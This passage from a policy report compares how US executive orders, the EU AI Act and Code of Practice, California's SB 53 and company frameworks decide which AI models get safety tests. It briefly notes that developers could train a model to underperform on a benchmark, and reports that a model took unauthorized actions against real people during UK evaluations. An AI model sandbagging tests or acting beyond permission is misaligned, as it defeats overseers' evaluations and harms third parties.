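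Third, the departments had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation, and can give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will get the model early.

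Under the order, the 30 days run before release to the other trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as running before public release. Suppose a company gives those partners its model on 17 September and launches it publicly on 1 October. The government's access could begin as early as 18 August, 44 days before the public launch. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government access for only one afternoon would still be within the order's terms.

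Finally, the order has a clause that rules out mandatory licensing and any "preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only Section 3, so the government keeps its powers under other laws, such as the export controls it applied to two Anthropic models ten days later. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer can't use it to challenge a designation.

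EO 14409 therefore doesn't require the developer of a covered frontier model to test it. If the developer volunteers, it gives officials access to the model and they do the testing. Compute has no role in the designation, so the NSA could designate Model C but not Model B, which used 36 times as much compute, and an outsider can't predict either decision.

### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August White House staff went through the framework with a larger group. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended.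 Forlini describes the document they reviewed as the current draft, so the text may still have been changing.

On the same day, three people familiar with the discussions told reporters that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but does not require the framework to be kept secret. Axios quoted the official as answering that even if something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

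Outsiders know about the contents mostly from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports three conditions for coverage: the model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents a national-security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined the last two.

If that account is right, the framework combines both methods in this section. "State-of-the-art" is a comparison with other models and, like the 2023 pledges, leaves unclear whether a model that ties with the best is covered. "National-security risk" lets officials decide and sounds broader than the order's cyber threshold.

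In the review process Nolan describes, companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch instead of early versions, and officials from several agencies would review them. The models would stay in high-security environments that log all access. The reported rules also limit employees' access, which Nolan takes to mean that a company's staff might be unable to use their model freely during the review.

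### The exemption for open models

The closed-source condition excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It does not appear in the order, which refers only to "AI models". Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, cite three people familiar with the policy as sources for the exemption. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* also reports that the White House told major developers in August that the programme would not include open-weight models.

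The exemption leaves out the models of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, three Chinese developers that release open weights. It would also leave out Model C if its developer published the weights, even if the model scored above the NSA's threshold. The government would then lose access to test these models before release. For an open model, only testing before release can prevent harm, because nobody can recall the weights once thousands of people have copied them.

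The exemption may not have prevented much testing so far. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models do not yet have the advanced capabilities of the top American models, so few of them might have met the threshold anyway. Chinese companies would also be unlikely to volunteer an unreleased model to an American spy agency. The wording could plausibly matter only for American developers of open models, some of whom see the exemption as a disadvantage. Nolan reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. Several independent accounts describe the exemption, but nobody has identified a test that it stopped.

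### Which companies have taken part

Nolan writes that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, but there is no public evidence that any of them has used it since. All of the government's known dealings with developers over unreleased or newly released models in 2026 began before the framework was ready.

| Developer and model | What happened | Date | Under the EO 14409 framework? |
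|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Agreed to let the Commerce Department test models before release | May | No, the order did not exist yet |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Worked with the government on security after export controls took them off the market | June | No, a separate legal power |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Previewed it to the government and limited the first release at the government's request | June to July | No, the framework was unfinished |
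| Google, 3.5 Flash Cyber | Gave the government access before release | July | No, the framework was unfinished |

The May agreements are the clearest commitments to testing, but even there the public record has shrunk. The Commerce Department announced them on 5 May (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The page with the details later disappeared from the government's website. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, which carries a Reuters story, found no official explanation. After the president signed the June order, the administration reportedly told the department's testing centre to stop publishing its model assessments (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026).

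GPT-5.6 is the best-documented case of a changed release plan. On 26 June OpenAI announced that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and that at the government's request it was releasing the model first to a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, a day after a report that the administration had approved the release.

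The sequence looks much like the one in the order, with the government first, trusted partners next and the public last. But the definition of a covered frontier model can hardly have caused it, because the departments still had five weeks to finish setting the threshold. OpenAI cited the request as its reason, and the Center for American Progress argues that the restrictions on Anthropic two weeks earlier made such a request hard to refuse. That is probably right, although OpenAI has not said so. It is also unclear how much testing took place, because a company can preview a model's capabilities in a meeting without letting officials test it.

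On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". He did not name any participating companies or say whether the agency had received an unreleased model. Defense One points out that "access" could range from an ordinary account on a company's service to a copy inside a government network. The NSA already uses versions of Anthropic's Mythos experimentally, but using a model to find weaknesses in networks is different from testing whether the model is safe to release.

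Britain has released more about its own tests of some of the same models. According to Nolan, the AI Security Institute disclosed that during its cybersecurity evaluations in July, Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The American framework has produced no comparable disclosure.

Little had changed by early December. The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner listed open questions about it, including who can read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

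By then the White House had turned to other arrangements. A task force called the Super Intelligence Force began work in October and told companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December the White House published deadlines for the six companies that had signed its September accord. Stan reports that, besides hiring an auditor, each must form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and that two more deadlines fall on 31 January.

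None of the five deadlines concerns the NSA's benchmark or the 30 days of access. The accord applies to named companies, so it doesn't need to define a frontier model, but it doesn't cover a seventh company with an equally capable model.

### The case for secrecy and flexibility

A classified benchmark has two advantages over a public one. If developers can see the test, they can train a model to do well on it or, if a high score brings unwanted attention, to do badly. A public test of hacking skill would also give foreign governments an idea of which attacks American officials fear most. De Mooy criticizes the framework but accepts that some technical detail should stay classified and that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable in principle.

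Leaving the decision to an official also avoids some of the problems with using compute as the test. The NSA can designate a distilled model that is unusually good at hacking, however little compute its developer used. It can also raise the threshold without a formal amendment when an ability that was alarming a year earlier has become common.

There is also a case for choosing the NSA, since few other agencies know as much about attacking computer networks. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued in May that it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies to lack early access to models with hacking abilities. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reports that he also wanted a role for the Commerce Department, but the order gives the department only a consulting role.

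### The objections

The most practical objection is that a developer can't tell in advance whether its model is covered. Model B's developer knows before training begins that California's law will apply, but to find out whether EO 14409 applies, it has to start building the model and then ask. The order lets developers ask while a model is still under development, and Axios reports that companies want this answer early. But a model's hacking skill may not be apparent until late in training, and a small company that was not at the August meeting may not know whom to ask.

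De Mooy proposes a remedy from export control. For decades the government has published technical limits, such as key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computer hardware, while keeping its assessment methods secret. Exporters could read the limits and tell whether their products were covered. De Mooy suggests a similar public screen for AI, based on compute or on broad categories of capability, while the detailed tests would stay classified.

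This would work better for compute than for capabilities. Anyone can check a key length, but whether a model is "able to break into a corporate network without help" depends on the network and on how many attempts the model gets. Even so, from a rough public description, the developer of a chatbot for schools would know that it could ignore the order, and Model B's developer would know to expect a call.

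De Mooy also wants a fixed end to each review. With GPT-5.6, nobody outside government knew when the review period started, what could extend it or what would happen when it expired. Under the proposal, a developer could release its model when the time expired unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave reasons. The developer could appeal a decision to another authority.

Another objection is that the NSA has too much unchecked control over the test. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. A benchmark can easily mislead, for example if a model scores well because the puzzles resemble its training data. Other researchers would probably notice such an error if the test were public, but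 it could last for years in a classified one.

The NSA has a reason to set the threshold low, though it may not act on that reason. The Federation does not raise this difficulty. Kosiba's remarks indicate that the agency wants the most capable models for its own work, and the order offers early access to covered models.

The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. They already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and the Federation admits that the extra step would take time and resources. Using these centres would protect the process from the companies' influence better than from the NSA's, because the centres depend on government sponsors and already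 work with the agencies whose judgement they would be checking.

Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, made the broader charge of de facto licensing in Lawfare, a legal publication. His article for the Center argues that the export controls, the limited release of GPT-5.6 and the secret framework together amount to a licence, though no single step created one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reached much the same conclusion. Nolan quotes him as expecting something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's rules.

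"Licensing" overstates the government's legal power. The order disclaims any power to license models, and De Mooy notes that the government has no statutory authority to make companies hand over their models under the order. The term describes company behavior fairly well in the one case on record, in which OpenAI changed its launch because officials asked. Whether it fits the framework itself depends on what happens to a company that declines to take part, and no company is known to have declined.

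## Which new versions must be tested again

Companies keep changing their models after testing them. A developer may train a model further, give it new tools, make a smaller and cheaper version, or offer customers a preview, and its own staff may use copies that are never released. A rule that covers the original model does not necessarily require new tests in each of these cases. That depends on other wording in the rule, usually about what counts as a release or how large a change must be to require testing.

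### What starts a new assessment in the EU

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, which gives it its general abilities. Anything the provider later develops from that run, before or after release, is still the same model. A version with months of extra reinforcement learning is therefore legally the same model, even if the company sells it under a new name. The provider must still test it, because the AI Act's duty to assess systemic risk continues throughout the model's life.

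The guidelines make no exception for previews. A provider places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, for example through a chatbot or a download, even if it charges nothing. Internal use also counts if the company relies on the model for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that writes most of the code for a company's chatbot might well qualify, but a copy used only for research experiments probably would not.

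Smaller versions of a model are harder to classify. A compressed copy comes from the same pre-training run, so it is the same model, but a distilled model may have had a large training run of its own. The guidelines mention distillation as one of the techniques that blur the line between models, but they do not specify whether a distilled model counts as a new one.

Treating all versions as one model can also delay a provider's duties, because models that predate the rules have until August 2027 to comply. If a company releases a new version this month from a pre-training run whose first version went on sale in early 2025, a literal reading of the guidelines would give the new version the later deadline too, though the Commission might not accept that. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to confirm which of their models the rules already bind and to write down why. Providers should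 also check for newer guidelines, since Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is more exact about timing and describes two levels of assessment. The lighter level consists of quick evaluations, often automated, at points that each company chooses and justifies in its safety framework. A company might run them every few months, or whenever training compute has grown by a certain amount.

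The company must complete the full assessment before it first places the model on the market, and again if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. One example is a material change in what the model can do, whether through further training, new tools or more computing power when it answers. The last two involve no training, so a model can need another full assessment even if its training FLOP count hasn't changed.

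If the company makes such a change on purpose, it must finish the assessment before releasing the changed model. It may reuse any earlier results that still apply. It must also update its report to the AI Office on its most capable models every six months, except for models that have not changed or that it is about to surpass.

### Relief for "similarly safe or safer" models

Under the Code, these duties are lighter for a model that is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have been through the full assessment, with its report delivered to the AI Office. The company must also understand the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

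The new model then has to meet three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. Its scores on short, up-to-date benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or small gains that add no material risk. And there must be no other reason, such as weaker safeguards, to suspect a material increase in risk.

The company makes this comparison separately for each danger. Suppose Model B scores 60 on a biology benchmark and 70 on a hacking benchmark, and its distilled student scores 48 and 78. The student could qualify for relief on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

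A company that qualifies does not have to bring in independent evaluators before release, give outside researchers free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. Its own staff must still assess the model, so these exemptions mostly reduce testing by outsiders. The company must justify its use of the exemptions to the AI Office, but the public may never learn of it.

The date in the definition of a reference model is the weak point, because it lets a model released in early 2025 serve as the reference without having had the full assessment. This probably matters little for leading models, which tend to score higher than anything from early 2025 and so fail the benchmark condition. It matters more for small, cheap models, which may have many more users.

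### California's "substantially modified" models

SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law does not define "substantially modified". Instead, as Gluck notes, each large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. Two companies could therefore make the same change to similar models, and only one would have to report it. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders can't tell what standard they use.

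SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A private preview for a few outside testers therefore requires no report. A public preview is less clear, because the developer could argue that the preview is meant to collect feedback, but it looks much more like a release if customers use it for ordinary work.

A copy that stays inside the company needs no transparency report either, but large developers must still send the state their regular summaries. According to Mayer Brown (2025), they must also describe in their safety frameworks how they review risks before deploying a model or using it extensively internally. California's duties on internal use are therefore wider than the EU's, which depend on what the company uses the copy for. However, developers have to decide for themselves when use becomes "extensive".

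A new report does not always mean new tests. A company whose framework allows it to rely on earlier results could presumably report those.

### GPT-4.1, released without a system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model aimed mainly at programmers, on 14 April 2025 (MacRumors, *OpenAI Launches New Coding-Focused GPT-4.1 Models*, 2025). Willison reported that developers had already been trying it for two weeks under the code name Quasar on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. OpenAI published no system card. According to Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), the company said this was because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

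CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* gives OpenAI's reasoning in more detail. A spokesperson cited the company's Preparedness Framework, which applies to new or updated releases with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that existing safeguards do not address. The spokesperson also cited a 2023 post that limited certain commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a phrase from that year's White House commitments.

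The Preparedness Framework is a doubtful justification because OpenAI published the version it cited on 15 April, the day after GPT-4.1 came out. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that this version had dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models. If GPT-4.1 was a fine-tuned version of an older model, as CyberScoop's account implies, the requirement should still have applied at release. Adler thought removing a commitment was better than keeping it and not following it, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer about what it had done.

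SplxAI, an outside company that sells red-teaming, set up a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security rules and tested it in more than 1,000 simulated cases. With the same instructions, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic or allow misuse. The testers got better results with new instructions, which took them four to five hours to write. The tests covered one chatbot's safeguards and did not measure the model's dangerous capabilities.

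On 14 May OpenAI opened a public web page of safety results. *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking* (2025) lists four kinds of test: harmful content, jailbreaks, hallucinations, and whether a model puts the developer's instructions above the user's. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT*, GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on an academic jailbreak test, behind o3 and even the small GPT-4o-mini, but 0.96 on jailbreaks written by people. In McKay's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT*, OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke defended the company's approach by saying that the model added no new ways of interacting with it and "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence".

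OpenAI later let Anthropic test GPT-4.1 too, in an exchange that included tests for jailbreaks, hallucinations and deception (Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*).

The wording very probably explains the missing system card, since OpenAI gave it as the reason. It is much less certain that OpenAI skipped any testing. The results from May show that it had run ordinary safety tests by then, though perhaps not before release. None of the four kinds of test on the page measures whether the model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI may have tested for those dangers privately, or it may have judged from o3's results that a weaker model did not need such tests.

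### Gemini 2.5 Pro, released as "experimental"

Three weeks earlier, on 25 March 2025, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, also without a system card, which Google calls a model card. Google defended this by pointing to the kind of release, since it could hardly argue that a model it presented as its most capable yet was behind the frontier. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told a reporter in early April that experimental releases were a limited way to gather feedback, and that a model card would follow when the model became generally available. Doshi added that Google had already done safety testing and adversarial red-teaming.

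Within a week, Google was offering the model to anyone with a free Gemini account, so the release was not very limited. Google published a short model card in mid-April, which critics called sparse, and more detailed results later that spring.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for experimental models. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through safety checks, including some by outside testers.

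By Google's account, the "experimental" label delayed only the publication of tests. Doshi gave the label as the reason for the delay, so the link is about as well established as in OpenAI's case. But nobody outside Google could confirm in March which tests it had finished, and the card appeared three weeks after release, too late to help anyone decide whether to use the model during that time.

Under the Code of Practice, published that July, the March release would have counted as placing the model on the market. A signatory would have had to finish its full assessment by then and give the AI Office either a complete report or an interim one, with the rest due within 15 business days. The public would not necessarily have learned more, because the Code sets no deadline for the published summary.

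### Minor releases that received more testing

OpenAI has since published safety results for several smaller releases. Its *GPT-5 System Card* concentrates on two main models and puts evaluations of related models in an appendix. When the company updated the two main models to GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it published an addendum with new results for both. The *GPT-5.1 System Card* also reports that OpenAI had expanded its standard pre-release checks to cover conversations with users who show signs of psychosis or mania, and unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. In May 2026, the company published a separate card for a faster everyday model, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, which has sections on jailbreaks, mental health and instructions hidden in material the model reads.

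By the standard OpenAI applied to GPT-4.1, a minor update like GPT-5.1 might have had no system card. OpenAI widened the testing by changing the wording of its own list of standard checks, and it describes the expansion as a change to its review before release. The new checks are still much narrower than a full evaluation of dangerous capabilities.

California's SB 53 may have influenced the later card, because the law's duty to report on substantially modified models was in force by May 2026. That duty was not yet in force when GPT-5.1 came out, and OpenAI had other reasons to look more closely at mental health, including public concern about how chatbots treat vulnerable users.

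### Model A after more training

Suppose Model A's developer gives it another 0.2×10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning and wants to release the result. This raises the total training compute by about 7%, from 3.0×10^25 to 3.2×10^25 FLOP.

| Rule | What it requires for the new version | Facts still missing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and guidelines | Continued risk assessment of the same model; no new notification for crossing the threshold | Whether an earlier version was on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |
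| Code of Practice, lighter evaluations | Quick tests, if the extra training reaches one of the developer's chosen points | Whether the developer signed the Code, and which points it chose |
| Code of Practice, full assessment | A full assessment before release, if the change materially undermines the earlier case for safety | Test results before and after the extra training |
| Code of Practice, "similarly safe or safer" | No outside evaluators for a given danger, if all the conditions hold | A suitable reference model and its scores |
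| SB 53 | Nothing, because the total is below 10^26 FLOP | None |
| A company framework worded like OpenAI's | Testing, if the version could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not address | How close the old version came to the threshold |

The same training would take Model B to 1.22×10^26 FLOP. SB 53 would then require a new transparency report if the change were substantial under the developer's own criteria. If a customer of Model A's developer did the training instead, that training would be far below the EU's threshold for outside modifiers.

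The most useful missing fact is how the new version's scores compare with the old one's. Even with only seven per cent more compute, reinforcement learning aimed at hacking could make the model much better at hacking while leaving its knowledge of biology almost unchanged. The developer has to run at least some quick tests to find out whether it must run the longer ones.

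## Which dangers must be tested for

A model that can help someone grow a pathogen may be useless at hacking a bank, so a developer needs a list of specific dangers to test for. That list usually comes from a definition, such as the definition of "dual-use foundation model" in EO 14110, "catastrophic risk" in California or "systemic risk" in the EU.

### The dual-use foundation model in EO 14110

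EO 14110 limited this category to broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters and dangerous abilities. The order's text, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), introduces three dangers with the words "such as by": chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control. These were only examples, so a model that was very good at crashing stock markets could also have qualified.

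Companies developing such models, or intending to, had to report their training plans, how they protected their models' weights (the trained parameters), and the results of any red-teaming. The order did not require them to do any red-teaming. The reports were supposed to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until that guidance existed, companies had to include any results they had on four subjects, which did not quite match the three dangers.

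| Danger in the definition | Nearest subject in the interim reporting duty |
|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Biological weapons only |
| Automated cyberattacks | Finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them |
| Evading human control through deception | Self-replication or propagation |
| None | Using software or tools "to influence real or virtual events" |

A company was therefore not clearly obliged to report finding that its model could help with nerve agents or had lied to its testers. The fourth subject probably meant a model that operates other software, though it can look like a reference to manipulation at first.

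The order used a simpler test to decide who had to report. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* calls this a placeholder definition and notes that compute was the only test for general-purpose models. Of Models A, B and C, only Model B would have exceeded the threshold.

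A model could meet one definition but not the other. Training a hypothetical protein model with 7 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens would take about 1.3×10^23 FLOP, enough to trigger the reporting duty. But the model would have too few parameters and too narrow a range of training data to be a dual-use foundation model under the first definition. Conversely, Model C might have had all three dangerous abilities without its developer having to file a report.

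### The reporting rule that was never finished

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have required companies to notify BIS every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations, including runs planned for the next six months, and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its thresholds for models and computing clusters. It planned a separate survey for biological models.

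The proposal's introduction repeated the four interim subjects, but the rule itself did not. It covered the results of "relevant" red-teaming and other information about safety, reliability or national security, so BIS could have asked about almost any danger.

BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the military. It therefore argued that the government had to know whether these models were reliable enough for use in aircraft and tanks, as well as whether an enemy could misuse them. This argument brought "dual-use" back towards its older meaning of having both civil and military uses.

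President Trump revoked EO 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. The proposed rule seems not to have advanced since then. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists it as proposed and not enacted. The bureau's spring 2025 agenda listed it under final rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). That listing is weak evidence that the rule was finalized, because the published list mixed pending rules with completed ones.

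The revocation ended the order's reporting requirement for developers of models like Model B. The order had not required these developers to test their models, and no developer is known to have dropped a test because of the revocation. The Defense Production Act is still law, so a later administration could ask for similar reports again.

### NIST AI 800-1, still a draft

NIST meant its guidance to turn the order's definition into practical advice. The second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2025), came out days before the order was revoked. It sets seven objectives, from identifying possible misuse to disclosing how the developer manages it, and has appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks.

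The draft reprints the order's three dangers but covers only deliberate misuse, not accidental harm. A model that escaped control without anyone misusing it would therefore mostly fall outside the guideline. The draft also goes beyond the order's examples by including sexual images of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent.

It also asks developers to consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it. If a model explains how to make a poison, for example, the tester has to find out how far a person would have got with a search engine.

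The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), an American civil-liberties group, noted that the draft does not help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination. It called this limited scope understandable and was glad the institute had stated it explicitly.

Comments on the second draft of AI 800-1 closed on 15 March 2025, and no final version has followed. The institute's web page for such documents, NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), still listed the second draft long afterwards. The institute's successor turned to measurement methods, starting with a draft numbered AI 800-2, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The revocation of EO 14110 is probably why AI 800-1 was abandoned, but this is not proven, because the draft also cited a statute and a presidential memorandum as grounds. The guideline was voluntary in any case.

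### Who lists which danger

The table dates each company's safety framework, and a developer should check for a newer version before relying on it.

| Danger | EO 14110 (revoked) | EO 14409 | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | UK institute's remit | Anthropic (Feb 2026) | OpenAI (Apr 2025) | Google DeepMind (Sept 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological | Yes |
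| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes | Yes | Tested, but no formal threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes, through deception | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as sabotage and automated research | Partly, as self-improvement | Yes |
| Manipulation | No | No | No | Yes | Research on persuasion | No | No | Yes |
| Discrimination and other rights harms | No | No | No | Developer must consider them | No work on bias | No | No | No |

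A "no" means that the danger is not on that list, but someone may still test for it. OpenAI, for example, has published results on bias in its system cards, outside the framework in the table.

EO 14409 has the shortest list because its benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. The unpublished framework might add other dangers, but this is hard to check. In November 2026 the government declined to release key documents to a non-profit group that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

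The EU's position on rights is harder to summarise in one table cell. The European Commission lists threats to fundamental rights alongside weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but the Code requires every signatory to assess only the other four. Rights belong to a second group of risks, which each company must consider but must assess only if it finds that its model poses them on a systemic scale. Two companies could therefore reach different conclusions about discrimination, and both might comply.

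Model A's developer therefore has to assess manipulation if it signs the Code and sells in Europe. But no rule in the table requires Model B's developer to test its larger model for manipulation if it sells only in the United States.

### California's numerical thresholds

SB 53 requires large developers to assess "catastrophic risk", which it defines by both the type and size of the harm. The risk must be that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. CSIS joins the two thresholds with "and", but the statute requires only one.

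The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct. The model might give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon or evade the control of its developer or user. Without meaningful human oversight, it might also carry out a cyberattack or commit an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

That last condition leaves a large gap. Suppose a gang uses Model B to write malicious code, but its members choose the targets and launch the attack, which costs hospitals $2 billion. The damage is well above the threshold, but the cyberattack part of the definition does not cover it because people supervised the attack. EO 14110 covered models that "enabled" cyber operations by others, and most criminals today would use a model that way.

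The single-incident rule matters for fraud. If a model working alone stole $5 million from each of 400 companies in unrelated thefts, the total would be $2 billion, but no single theft would come close to the threshold.

SB 53's definition excludes harm from information that people can already find in a similar form outside a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The first exclusion gives testers the same problem as marginal risk in AI 800-1, because a dangerous answer means little until they have compared it with what is available from other sources.

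CSIS reports that SB 1047, the vetoed bill, used a threshold of $500 million in damage, and that lawmakers cut SB 53's casualty threshold from 100 to 50 before it passed. New York and Illinois then adopted 50 too. The lower threshold brings more scenarios within the law, but it probably changes few tests, because nobody can run an evaluation that distinguishes a model able to help kill 60 people from one able to help kill 90.

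OpenAI's threshold is much higher than California's. Its 2025 framework concerns "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 200 people would fall below that threshold but would still be catastrophic under California's definition, which OpenAI must also meet.

The EU's list of systemic risks determines what a company tests for. Its definition of a "serious incident", which can be the death of one person or a violation of fundamental rights, determines what the company must report after something has gone wrong. CSIS therefore overstates the difference in testing when it contrasts the American figures with that definition.

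### OpenAI and persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. Version 2, published on 15 April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI now handles persuasion outside the framework, through measures that include banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations.

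The new version also requires the harm in a tracked category to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits these conditions badly, because the damage from a swayed election is grave but slow, and hard to measure in deaths or dollars.

The published tests changed immediately. The GPT-4.5 system card, from February 2025, rated the model a medium risk for persuasion and included two tests in which it tried to manipulate another model. In one it had to get the other model to make a donation, and in the other it had to trick that model into using a secret word. The card for o3 and o4-mini appeared the day after the framework changed, and its Preparedness section reported results only for the three new categories. The GPT-5 card, from August 2025, had no persuasion category either.

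The wording is almost certainly the reason, because the cards follow the framework's categories and the change took effect within a day. This does not show whether OpenAI stopped testing persuasion internally.

Three months later the EU published its Code of Practice, which requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, roughly the use of persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. OpenAI signed the Code, and so took on a duty to assess a danger it had just removed from its own list. Its reports to the AI Office are confidential, so it may be running these tests without the public knowing. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The Code may have encouraged this, but Google could have recognised the danger without it.

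### Britain drops "safety"

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office.

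Bias had been a small part of the institute's published work. Its case studies from February 2024 included one on bias in language models, but its first large set of results, published that May, covered chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, autonomous agents and jailbreaks. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers largely the same topics and has no tests of bias.

It does, however, cover political persuasion and emotional dependence on chatbots. Researchers from the institute helped run one of the largest studies of AI persuasion, which involved nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 19 language models. The study appeared in *Science* ten months after the name change.

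The announcement is the best explanation for the absence of bias tests, but the institute had run few of them before it. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said at the time that its focus had been on security from the start, and the published results mostly support this.

### The American institute and its public reports

The US AI Safety Institute also dropped "safety" from its name. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

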